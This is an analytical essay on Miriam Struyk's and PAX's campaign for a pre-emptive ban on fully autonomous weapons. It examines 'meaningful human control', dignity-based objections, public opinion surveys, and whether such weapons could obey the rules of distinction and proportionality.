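# Miriam Struyk's case for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons

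## What did Miriam Struyk want banned, and what human control did she demand?

In 2013, the Dutch peace activist Miriam Struyk began campaigning for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, which their opponents usually call killer robots. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Struyk and her colleagues thought it very likely that none existed yet. They wanted states to agree on a pre-emptive ban, a treaty that would prohibit developing, producing and using these weapons before any army had them in service.

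Struyk came to autonomous weapons through other disarmament work. She joined PAX, the largest peace organisation in the Netherlands, in 1996, and first worked in the Balkans after the Yugoslav war. By PAX's account, she later spent ten years building and leading its humanitarian disarmament department, played a leading role in creating the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and headed the killer robots programme. PAX then made her Director of Programmes. In April 2013, PAX and several other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, and Struyk joined its board.

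The campaign focused mainly on Geneva, where states meet under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for prohibiting or restricting weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. CCW members, who decide by consensus, first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. Much of the debate there concerned international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. It requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

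Only some of the texts in which Struyk made her case are hers alone. These include a talk to diplomats, *Side event Killer Robots at CCW, May 15 2014*, a blog post summarising her speech at the UN in New York that October, and her remarks in a public debate in The Hague in November 2017, as reported in Militaire Spectator's *Autonome wapens* (2017). She wrote the article *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar* (2013), or "Robotisation of the army, a real danger", and the report *Deadly Decisions* (2014) with Merel Ekelhof, who was a law student and an intern at PAX when they began. She wrote an opinion piece in November 2015 with Jan Gruiters, PAX's general director. PAX's policy note *Stop Killer Robots* (2015) names her only as the contact person, so its claims are the organisation's.

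*Deadly Decisions* contains the fullest statement of the case. Ekelhof and Struyk raised eight objections:

1. Leaving the decision to kill to a machine is unethical in itself.
2. Governments will go to war more easily when their own soldiers run no risk.
3. The weapons cannot tell combatants from civilians.
4. They cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
5. Nobody can fairly answer for an unlawful killing by a machine.
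6. Secret operations become easier and public scrutiny harder.
7. The weapons will terrify and embitter the people who live under them, and invite retaliation.
8. They are cheap and easy to copy, so they will spread to many states and armed groups.

### The two marks of the banned class

Ekelhof and Struyk defined fully autonomous weapons as weapons that "can select and engage targets without human intervention". They added that the human is then out of the loop, with "no (or very limited) meaningful human control". The words "or very limited" widen the class considerably. In their article of the year before, Struyk and Ekelhof had described weapons that choose and attack without any human intervention. Because somebody always switches a weapon on, a ban on machines with no human involvement would cover very little. The requirement for *meaningful* control means the ban can cover a weapon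 even when an operator is sitting next to it.

In the 2015 note, PAX reduced the definition to two features, both of which a weapon must have: full autonomy over the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, and the absence of meaningful human control over those functions. PAX accepted that a weapon may perhaps refuel, take off and land on its own. Ekelhof and Struyk had taken the same position on the X-47B, an experimental American aircraft that can land itself on an aircraft carrier. They considered self-landing a possible first step towards a fully autonomous weapon, but did not think the law should prohibit it in itself.

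Ekelhof and Struyk argued that a fully autonomous weapon does more than carry out its programmers' decisions. It searches for a target rather than following a set path to a set target, and its program lets it select one that no person has picked.

PAX also used a vocabulary common in the field, which sorts weapons by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the robot can select and attack a target only on a person's order. With a human *on* the loop, a person supervises and can cancel or adjust what the robot does. With the human *out of* the loop, the robot selects and attacks by itself after activation, and no person has adequate control over it. PAX wanted to ban only this last kind, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on what counts as "adequate" control, which is discussed below.

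### What falls outside

Armed drones fall outside the ban because a remote operator selects the target and decides whether to strike. PAX said explicitly in 2015 that it sought no ban on armed drones and no debate about unarmed military robots. It was concerned with the next step, which it called the "kill-decision". Struyk and Ekelhof had been less careful at the end of their 2013 article, where they drew the line at arming a robot. Taken literally, that would ban every armed drone, which conflicts with the distinction they made earlier in the article. Their definition is a better guide to what they meant.

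The defensive systems that armies already had are harder to classify. Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets, mortar fire, aircraft and drones. The American Phalanx and the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper, which the Dutch navy has used since the 1980s, shoot down missiles that approach a ship. Patriot is a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. The SGR-A1, an armed South Korean sentry robot with a fully automatic mode, guards the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

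Struyk and Ekelhof put the degree of human involvement in Patriot and Goalkeeper at almost nil. They noted that Patriot can track targets, tell friend from foe, and calculate and guide an attack entirely automatically. They still called these weapons automatic rather than fully autonomous, because each has a fixed task in a confined space and follows a set algorithm, and a human can intervene. PAX added in 2015 that most systems of this sort are stationary and defensive.

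This is the weakest part of the definition. If meaningful human control is the test, a Patriot battery that runs with almost no human involvement ought to fail it. The battery is exempt because its job is narrow, but that depends on its surroundings and not on how much a person decides. The exemption is easy to accept for a gun that fires at missiles closing on a warship, since few civilians are likely to wander into the line of fire, but much harder to accept for the SGR-A1, which watches for people. Struyk and Ekelhof opened their article by asking whether a robot can tell a wounded soldier who wants to surrender from one who is still fighting. They answered that it probably can't, and placing the robot on a guarded border doesn't change that.

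Ekelhof and Struyk themselves saw a further problem with the timing of a ban on development. A robot is not a weapon until somebody arms it, so a developer could work on the aircraft, sensors and targeting software for years, and the ban would apply only at the last stage.

### How much control is enough

Struyk's most concrete account of the control she wanted is in the 2013 article, which she wrote with Ekelhof. They argued that the operator must have enough information to form an adequate picture of the target area and of the effects of a possible attack, and that meaningful control had to be more than pressing a button when a light comes on. They complained that in some existing systems the human could only veto an attack within a few seconds, and that in others the human only programmed an area of operation in advance.

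A weapon can have a human in the loop or on it and still lack the meaningful control that Struyk and Ekelhof asked for. An operator who presses a button when a light comes on, knowing nothing about why it came on, is formally in the loop because the weapon can't fire without the order. But the operator has judged nothing, and on this view the machine has in effect picked the target. Similarly, an operator with only a few seconds to veto an attack is on the loop, but has no time to find out whether there is a reason to stop it.

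In 2015, PAX made the standard slightly more exact by requiring that the person in control be able to reach a well-considered decision about, for instance, whether the attack is proportionate and whether it distinguishes between civilians and combatants. That rules out both uninformed and hurried operators, since neither can reach such a decision. According to Militaire Spectator, Struyk added at the 2017 debate that humans must always be able to recall the systems. The power of recall would not meet the earlier demands on its own, because it is only a veto that can be used until later. Recall matters because of what can happen between a weapon's launch and its attack.

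PAX had addressed that interval in the 2015 note, in reply to the view that a commander keeps enough control by limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate. PAX argued that people must remain able to intervene in a meaningful way, because conditions on the ground shift quickly. A place without civilians can fill with them, for example when refugees start to move, and the commander cannot control that and often cannot foresee it. Suppose a commander establishes that an area holds only enemy troops and sends in a weapon that may attack anything it classifies as a fighter there during the next six hours. If refugees walk into the area in the third hour, the decision to launch rests on facts that are no longer true, and the only remaining safeguard is the weapon's own ability to recognise them.

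The example works against long missions on land, but it is weaker against a weapon that searches for targets for only ten minutes or operates far out at sea. PAX later took this into account. Its 2021 paper *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty for autonomous weapons is necessary") lists limits on time, area and type of target among the measures that help to secure human control, along with an understanding of how the system works, time to deliberate, predictable behaviour and, possibly, a way to intervene after activation. PAX wrote that no single measure is enough and that the right mixture depends on the setting, with more required in a city than on the open sea. This also gives PAX a better reason for not seeking to ban Phalanx than any it offered in 2015.

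### A term without an agreed meaning

Struyk's proposal depends on the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. A fully autonomous weapon is one without such control, so until states agree what makes control meaningful, they do not know what they would be banning. In the 2015 note, PAX acknowledged that it was still unresolved which functions a human must control, when the control is sufficient, and whether it must extend to each individual attack, to the weapon system as a whole, or to the critical functions. The answer to the last question matters because a rule that requires control over each attack would forbid weapons that a rule about the system as a whole would permit.

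The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was useful, because it is hard to imagine as many states endorsing a precise threshold. PAX counted two thirds of the states that spoke at the CCW's April 2015 meeting as referring to the need for such control. In her October 2014 post, Struyk advised governments to start with statements on that need rather than wait for a comprehensive policy, which might seem too difficult at that stage. Her own organisation's wording could also be loose. PAX's *Killer robots to remain science fiction* sums up her statement at the opening of the May 2014 meeting as a call for "some level of human control", which the operator with the button and the light would satisfy. By 2017 she acknowledged that an international definition had proved hard to reach, and PAX wanted the treaty itself to define meaningful human control and set out how to enforce it.

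Struyk's co-author Ekelhof made one of the better challenges to this way of drawing the line. She argued in 2015 that more autonomy in a weapon need not mean less human control, because people exercise control throughout the targeting process, in which armed forces decide what to attack, with what, and under which conditions. Looking only at the final seconds of that process misses most of the human decisions. Roorda (2015), who thanked Ekelhof for her comments, similarly concluded in *NATO's Targeting Process* that states may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, provided that people keep making the critical decisions about when and how to use them. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof still held that any analysis of meaningful human control should have military targeting practice at its core.

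The same weapon can count as having a human in or out of the loop, depending on how the loop is defined. An article in Armex (2016), a Dutch defence magazine, described two definitions. If the loop covers only selecting and attacking a target, a weapon that does both by itself has the human out of the loop. If it is the "wider loop" of the whole targeting process, the human is inside it, because people decided to deploy the weapon and programmed it, making choices about targets as they did so. A Dutch advisory committee took the wider view. The Dutch government reported to parliament that the committee considered control meaningful when people make informed, conscious choices based on adequate information about the target, the weapon and the context, and that it saw no need for new rules.

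That standard sounds much like Struyk and Ekelhof's informed operator, but the two sides disagree about when the informed choice has to happen. Ekelhof's description of how armed forces work usefully corrects the picture of a lone operator at a console, and PAX has accepted part of it. In the 2021 paper, PAX granted that decisions elsewhere in the targeting process, or even at the design stage, can contribute to human control, but insisted that all of them must serve control over the effects of an attack on the target and its surroundings. The case of the refugees shows why. Everyone in the targeting process may have chosen carefully and on good information, yet by the third hour nobody controls what happens to the people who have just arrived. Careful planning can make that situation rare, but it can't replace a person who is able to notice it.

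### From a pre-emptive ban to a ban with regulation

The campaign originally demanded a pre-emptive ban that would stop states from developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Wareham (2014), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, put this demand to the CCW on behalf of 51 organisations in 24 countries. Ekelhof and Struyk made the same demand and added a moratorium on work on the weapons and on their use until states had concluded a treaty. Weapons outside the banned class would not be affected.

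PAX's *Killer Robots* now calls on states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate all other autonomous weapons, so that armies use them within legal and ethical norms. The demand for regulation rests on a much broader definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs rather than direct human inputs, so that the user does not know exactly where and when it will attack. On a plain reading, that definition covers Iron Dome, Phalanx and Patriot. In 2013 the only question about such systems was whether they were killer robots, but under the newer scheme they need their own rules even if they are not. PAX's summary of its demand also no longer uses the word "pre-emptive", and the organisation points to weapons with growing autonomy already in use in the war in Ukraine.

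PAX also changed what it wanted banned. In its 2021 paper, it proposed to ban weapons that armies cannot use with meaningful human control, such as systems that alter their own critical parameters through machine learning while deployed. It also proposed to ban every autonomous weapon whose target profile, the pattern its sensors look for, is a human being. This second ban depends on what the weapon is built to attack, not on the disputed phrase "meaningful human control". It would apply to the SGR-A1 in its automatic mode, which PAX had left outside the ban in 2015.

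## Why did Struyk think it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even lawfully?

Struyk's first objection to autonomous weapons was moral. In her talk to diplomats in Geneva, *Side event Killer Robots at CCW* (2014), she argued that states should not let anyone develop such a weapon, let alone deploy it, even if it could comply with the laws of war. She believed that none ever would. She saw the central question as one of human dignity, not of balancing military gain against civilian harm.

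### From restraint to dignity

Struyk began with a warning from Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian political writer, against assuming that an act is moral because it is legal. She said the law sets only a minimum standard for soldiers in combat, and we expect them to show more restraint than it requires. She called this "reluctant professionalism". For example, the laws of war generally allow a sniper to shoot an enemy soldier who is eating breakfast with no weapon in reach, but some snipers would not do it.

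Struyk argued that only people can show this kind of restraint. She relied on Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns had written that people are flawed and sometimes inhumane, but can also rise above the legal minimum. A robot, Struyk said, can by definition never act humanely. She described people as moral agents who think, reflect, and "set and pursue ends for themselves", an idea she took from Immanuel Kant. This ability matters especially in war, where nobody can fix the ends beforehand. Moral agents can also refuse, as a soldier might if his government ordered him to kill its own citizens.

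Struyk concluded that letting a machine decide to kill is outsourcing morality, which violates human dignity. She quoted Robert Latiff, a former US major general, who called death by algorithm "the ultimate indignity" because it reduces people to things.

The last step needs more support than she gave it. A bullet is not a moral agent either, and nobody objects to rifles on that ground. The difference must be that a person has decided to fire the rifle at this target. With a fully autonomous weapon, people wrote its program and decided to launch it, but nobody judged that this particular man should die here and now. Restraint alone can't support the objection. A programmer could tell a weapon to hold its fire more often than the law requires, for instance never to shoot at anyone who is eating. Still, nobody would have decided about the people it did shoot, so the objection has to be about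 who decides.

Struyk was concerned for the dignity of several groups. Her most developed argument was about the people under attack. She also named the soldiers and the civilians in whose name a state would deploy the weapons. On the soldiers' dignity, she mentioned military people who called this a technology for cowards or worried about what would remain of the ethics of being a warrior. She gave no separate argument for the civilians, but one could argue that a state that kills on their behalf owes them at least a person's judgment that the killing is justified. Drawing on Heyns, she also asked whether it demeans all of us to know that we could become collateral damage in a machine's calculations.

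Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, developed the point about the victims in a 2018 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. They argued that respect for human life means keeping killing to a minimum, while respect for dignity means appreciating the gravity of a decision to kill. A weapon could therefore keep deaths to a minimum and still fail to respect dignity, because dignity also concerns how the decision to kill is made.

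### Heyns's question

Ekelhof and Struyk built *Deadly Decisions* around a question that Heyns had put to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. Heyns asked whether it might still be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even if the machines could comply with the laws of war and were proven to save lives on average. If it is wrong, Heyns wrote, no other consideration can justify deploying them, however competent they become.

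Once sensors and software are good enough, the legal objection that robots confuse civilians with fighters no longer applies, but Heyns's moral question remains. The moral objection also covers people whom the legal objections barely protect. An enemy soldier in the field is a lawful target, so a robot that recognises and shoots him makes no legal mistake, but in Struyk's view it still violates his dignity.

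Heyns wanted time to answer the question, so in 2013 he called only for a moratorium. Struyk had already answered it and wanted a ban. Heyns later moved closer to her position. According to Human Rights Watch, in 2016 he and another UN rapporteur, Maina Kiai, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control.

### Would a robot without anger behave better?

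The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could be more ethical in battle than soldiers because they feel nothing. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, lays out this case in detail before arguing against lethal weapons on other grounds. In a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on troops who had served in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines thought that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Four per cent of soldiers and 7 per cent of marines admitted harming a non-combatant unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. A robot also has no life to protect. A soldier who can't tell whether a boy's gun is a toy may shoot out of fear, but a robot can wait or move closer, and if the gun is real the army loses only a machine.

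Ekelhof and Struyk replied that a commander can use a robot, like any other weapon, out of anger or revenge. They added that emotions also restrain cruelty. They pointed to soldiers who desert when the state orders them to kill civilians, as in Syria, and to Dave Grossman, a US lieutenant colonel who holds that people are innately reluctant to kill their own kind. PAX similarly argued in its 2015 note that a robot without hatred also lacks empathy, forgiveness and compassion, and that a professional soldier has to weigh and master all of these feelings before deciding whether to attack.

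Much of this disagreement is empirical, and neither side has the data to settle it. The Surgeon General's figures show how badly some angry troops behave, but not how a robot would behave in their place. Grossman's work is also awkward for PAX, because Ekelhof and Struyk cite it in their next chapter as finding that killing gets psychologically easier with distance, as it seems to for bomber and missile crews. If so, a drone operator thousands of kilometres away may feel little reluctance to kill, yet PAX did not want to ban armed drones.

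The soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd is a better example because it works even if soldiers are no kinder than robots on average. A ruler who wants to massacre protesters needs many people to go along with it, and sometimes they refuse. An engineer could program a weapon to reject certain orders, but the ruler would still control the software, even if the weapon had better sensors than a soldier and no fear or anger.

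### Public revulsion and the Martens Clause

Ekelhof and Struyk also thought that most people already feel that this kind of killing is wrong. They wrote that whenever PAX spoke about the subject, the public reacted with disbelief or horror, and nobody ever found the idea attractive. People who come to hear a peace organisation do not represent the public well, but Ekelhof and Struyk used this reaction in a legal argument based on the Martens Clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Under its modern form, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

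Human Rights Watch explains that lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On the narrowest reading, it is only a reminder that an act is not lawful just because no treaty forbids it. Others treat humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards, so a weapon that offends either is unlawful. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese used them as guides for interpreting unclear rules. Ekelhof and Struyk needed the second reading, because they held that pursuing a weapon that citizens strongly disapprove of should count as a violation of international law. The United States rejected that reading at the CCW and denied that the clause prohibits any particular weapon, but it accepted that humanity and public conscience are relevant to the ethics of automation in war.

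As evidence of public opinion, Ekelhof and Struyk cited a survey by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts. For *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) had the polling firm YouGov question 1,000 Americans in May 2013. The question contrasted drones with weapons that make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". Thirty-nine per cent strongly opposed the trend towards using such weapons and 16 per cent somewhat opposed it, while 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. Fifty-three per cent supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life, and 19 per cent opposed it. The margin of error was 3.6 points. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about "fully autonomous weapons", but Carpenter found that the label made no significant difference.

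Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, at 73 per cent. That fits Struyk's impression, which she admitted she had not researched, that many military people had serious problems with the technology. But the figure is uncertain, because a sample of 1,000 Americans probably contains few serving soldiers. Carpenter added in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), that many of the undecided leaned towards caution, and that the most common reason for supporting the weapons was to protect American troops. Hardly anyone thought of Arkin's argument that robots might commit fewer crimes against foreign civilians.

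Later polls found similar majorities in most countries. In December 2020 the polling company Ipsos questioned nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the campaign. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 62 per cent opposed using the weapons and 21 per cent supported it. Two thirds of the opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line. In an earlier Ipsos poll, however, reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Indians favoured the weapons by 50 per cent to 37, and Israelis split evenly.

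These polls gave little context, and many people change their minds when researchers supply some. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran an experiment in which support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that opposition is "contextual". Carpenter disputed that this approach measures conscience, and Horowitz granted that Carpenter had shown widespread opposition in principle.

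In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) report results that pose a larger problem for Struyk. They told 999 Americans about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander could strike a suspected training camp with a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Only 7 per cent of those given no information about errors preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were about ten times higher among participants told that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents than among those told that both drones were equally likely to do so. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill than for a human pilot to do so, but 71 per cent saw no difference between the two drones in terms of human dignity.

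The three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran a further experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. Information about errors changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

Recent polls suggest that the public is uneasy about autonomous weapons but not firmly opposed. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defence system, which probably made it easier to accept. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions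 lowered support for this system, but a belief that AI benefits society raised it about four times as strongly. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons, a broader category, and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed if people thought another country was building them.

The surveys support Struyk's claim that people dislike the idea of letting a machine decide to kill, but not her account of why. She held that it is wrong even when the machine makes no mistakes. Many people in these experiments objected because they expected it to make mistakes, and gave up the objection when told otherwise. But in another survey by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, people who thought the two drones equally error-prone still tended to prefer the one with a human pilot. Preferring a human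 when all else is equal is a much weaker position than refusing to let a machine decide to kill, whatever its advantages.

Human Rights Watch accepts that polls are not a sufficient measure of public conscience, partly because answers depend on the question, and gives more weight to the views of people who have thought about the matter at length. PAX helped gather such views. Struyk told the diplomats that it had recently started an interfaith letter calling for a ban, and that bishops (including Desmond Tutu), Quakers and Islamic groups had responded well. More than 160 religious leaders, including Buddhists and Jews, signed the declaration in 2014. They described the weapons as an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life, almost exactly as Struyk did in her talk. For a believer, the sacredness of life explains why killing demands a human conscience. But Struyk said that religion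 has no monopoly on ethics, and a secular defender of her view needs another explanation.

### Death by algorithm and death by bomb

Some philosophers deny that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka summarise the critics' arguments that it may not matter to the victim whether a human or a machine does the killing, that soldiers often fall short of the standard campaigners set for robots, and that "dignity" is too vague to decide the issue. Wood thinks the objection to letting machines decide to kill relies on moral intuitions that not everybody shares.

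Human Rights Watch writes that a killing violates dignity if the killer takes no account of the victim's worth as an individual. The difficulty is that most deaths from artillery and bombing also violate dignity by that standard, so autonomous weapons would not be new in this respect. For example, when a shell kills a soldier in a trench, the crew may have fired it from twenty kilometres away without knowing he existed, so nobody considered his individual worth.

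Struyk's view is easier to defend if it requires only that some person judged this attack, at this time and place, to be justified, and could have judged otherwise. Nobody has to contemplate the victim's life. The officer who ordered the shelling can meet that standard, but a landmine cannot, because it kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after anyone last thought about the field. Struyk's side can accept the comparison between a mine and a killer robot, since many states have banned anti-personnel mines. But they did so largely because mines kill civilians indiscriminately, so the comparison shows that her view is consistent without proving it.

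People can have a claim to a proper decision as well as a correct result. A court that convicts by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if the defendant is guilty and never finds out about the coin. The objection that victims don't care who kills them is therefore weaker than it sounds. But war gives its targets no hearing, so their claim to a proper decision can't be as strong as a defendant's.

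### If the machine saved lives

The hardest case for Struyk is the one Heyns conceded at the outset. If soldiers taking a town would kill twenty civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill ten, insisting on soldiers means accepting ten more civilian deaths so that a person makes each decision. One can reply that some acts, such as torture, are wrong even when they save lives. But a torture victim suffers terribly, whereas the enemy fighters in the town would die either way, and respecting their dignity would mean the deaths of civilians who could have lived.

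Two other replies are better. Wood grants all of Arkin's claims but asks why such a machine would need to kill. If it aims better than any human and can take risks that no soldier could, it can often disable an enemy instead, and the laws of war forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. This argument works best against a robot with a rifle, because a drone that carries only missiles can't take care to wound rather than kill. The other reply is that an army could put the same sensors and software into a weapon that a person still commands. The machine could warn of civilians, or even block an attack, while a human kept the decision to fire. That would save many of the same lives. It wouldn't help when the enemy jams communications or a human is too slow, which is when armies most want autonomy.

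PAX did not hold to the absolute position throughout. In the 2015 note, it repeated that a machine must not decide over life and death even if it could comply with the laws of war. A few pages later, it discussed hypothetical cases in which the weapons seem acceptable. It wrote that the very small chance of lawful use in limited situations is no reason to oppose a treaty, unless someone can make a plausible case that the weapons would considerably benefit the protection of civilians. This exception comes from PAX rather than Struyk, and it concerns when to oppose a treaty, not when killing is right. But it allows a large enough benefit to civilians to count against a ban, and Struyk had rejected that kind of balancing in Geneva. The exception makes the position easier to defend, but the moral objection is then no longer separate from the question of how well the weapons would perform.

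## Could such weapons obey the laws of war, and who would answer for their mistakes?

Apart from her moral objection, Struyk believed that no fully autonomous weapon would ever obey the laws of war. She and Ekelhof supported this in *Deadly Decisions* with claims about machines, some of which are less convincing today. The problem of who answers for an unlawful killing would remain even if the weapons rarely made mistakes.

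### Telling fighters from civilians

Ekelhof and Struyk argued that the rule against attacking civilians, known as distinction, had become harder to follow because wars had moved into towns. Insurgents who could not beat an army in the open hid among civilians, and armies, now equipped with more precise weapons, became more willing to attack them there.

On an open battlefield, a machine might get by with recognising tanks and uniforms, but in a town a man carrying a rifle may be an insurgent, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his stock, all with much the same shape. Ekelhof and Struyk concluded that a weapon would have to understand both the situation and the intentions of the people in it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists the clues people use to do this, such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language.

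The main legal objection came from Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), he separated weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the desert. Schmitt argued that armed forces may likewise lawfully use an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all if no civilians are nearby, for instance against tanks in a remote desert or from a warship far from shipping routes. On this view, the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets limits where an army may use the weapon but gives no reason to ban it altogether.

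Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) replied that armies do not keep to such places. Defenders of cluster munitions also cited empty deserts, but armies used these weapons in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is a good practical reason to distrust the desert example, but it does not refute Schmitt's legal point.

Schmitt also thought the critics asked more of machines than of people. Pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see, and nobody calls those missiles unlawful because the pilot couldn't read the enemy's face. In 1988, the computers of the American warship Vincennes correctly showed that an Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them and shot it down. The example is a strong one for air defence, where the facts that matter are height and speed. It tells us less about a street, where a person's intentions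 are often what matters.

### Weighing deaths against military gain

Ekelhof and Struyk argued that no programmer can turn the rule against excessive civilian harm, known as proportionality, into a formula, such as three dead children for one low-level terrorist. Civilian deaths and military gains have no common unit, and the gain depends on the circumstances, as Schmitt agreed. For example, an attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings a greater military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Attackers must also keep making this judgment during the attack, because the law requires them to call it off if they find that the civilian harm will be excessive.

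Ekelhof and Struyk illustrated proportionality with a soldier who approaches with or without his hands raised. Their example is about distinction, because proportionality protects civilians and the soldier isn't one. He is a lawful target unless he raises his hands to surrender, and then nobody may attack him, even if killing him would bring a military advantage.

The example does show how much can depend on a small movement. Suppose a robot is about to fire when the soldier lifts one arm. He may be surrendering with the other arm broken, signalling to the men behind him, or preparing to throw a grenade. A camera can detect the arm, but the robot also has to interpret the gesture, perhaps within a second or two. A human soldier can misinterpret it too.

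A better example for proportionality is a weapon that is about to attack a tank when a bus stops next to it. The weapon must estimate how many passengers the attack would kill and decide whether destroying the tank is worth that many lives. Schmitt thought machines could make the estimate. Armed forces already calculate likely civilian casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. He did not expect machines to judge military advantage well in the near future, so he proposed that people make most of that judgment beforehand. A commander would set a deliberately low limit on civilian harm for attacking a tank, and the software could raise it if, for instance, it found many tanks together.

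Human Rights Watch objected that an attack must be proportionate when it happens, not when somebody designs or launches the weapon. A commander who sets the limit in the morning does not know about the bus. Schmitt's adjustments would help only with changes the programmers had anticipated.

The commander could avoid most of this difficulty by setting the limit at zero, so that the weapon fires only when no civilian harm is predicted. It would then not have to weigh lives against tanks. But it would still have to recognise when civilians are present, so its compliance with the law would depend on distinction. The army would also lose many lawful opportunities to attack, and an enemy could protect its tanks by parking them near houses.

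### How the technical claims have aged

Ekelhof and Struyk relied heavily on Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In April 2013, Sharkey told a parliamentary briefing in London that vision systems could just about tell a person from a car, but not from a statue or a dog standing on its hind legs. According to Struyk and Ekelhof's 2013 article, he was certain that robots would at most learn to tell a tank from a school bus in the next twenty years. But Arkin had speculated in 2009 that machines might match people at discrimination within twenty years.

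Sharkey's description is out of date, and his forecast was far too pessimistic. He had said that laboratory systems could recognise faces and expressions, but not when people were moving in real time. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes surveillance systems that recognise people by face, voice or gait, and companies that sell software for spotting weapons in video.

The same report describes a researcher's test of an AI model that a weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only made the model more confident. Human Rights Watch also warns that a weapon could mistake a shiny cane for a gun, or male civilians for fighters because most fighters in the military records used to train it were men.

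Errors can also fall mainly on one group. In tests of three commercial programs that determine a person's gender from a photograph, the error rate for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8 per cent. For darker-skinned women, it was above 20 per cent in one program and above 34 per cent in the other two. These results show that a low error rate for one group does not guarantee a low rate for another, but they date from 2018 and concern a different task, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a weapon would be today.

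Armies increasingly use AI to suggest targets to people, and these tools do much of what an autonomous weapon would have to do. Some locate a target through a mobile phone, but data from phone masts give only a rough position and cannot establish who is carrying the phone. Others search a population for people who share characteristics with known fighters. Both methods can identify the wrong person, and a better camera would not correct this, because a system may misinterpret its data even when its sensors work well. But people also draw wrong conclusions from phone data, so these mistakes do not show that a machine would do worse than a soldier.

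None of this evidence can settle whether a machine could ever comply. Ekelhof and Struyk did not separate that question from whether machines can comply now. They wrote that programmers cannot make these weapons reach sound decisions about who is a civilian, then immediately added that the machines' intelligence "currently" makes it impossible to apply the rule. Sharkey was more careful. He suspected that human-level discrimination, with common sense and awareness of the battlefield, might be beyond computation, but he had no proof. *Beyond the Ban* calls scholars who say that autonomous weapons will never comply "techno-pessimists". Human Rights Watch itself wrote in 2025 only that compliance seemed unlikely or implausible.

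To show that no machine will ever comply with the laws of war, Struyk's side needs an argument that does not depend on the failures of today's machines. Ekelhof and Struyk offered one when they wrote that nobody can program a robot in advance for the perhaps infinite number of situations in a war. This is a good objection to a robot that follows rules written one at a time, but a much weaker one to a system that learns from examples and can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule. The wheelchair test shows only that such a system can learn the wrong lesson.

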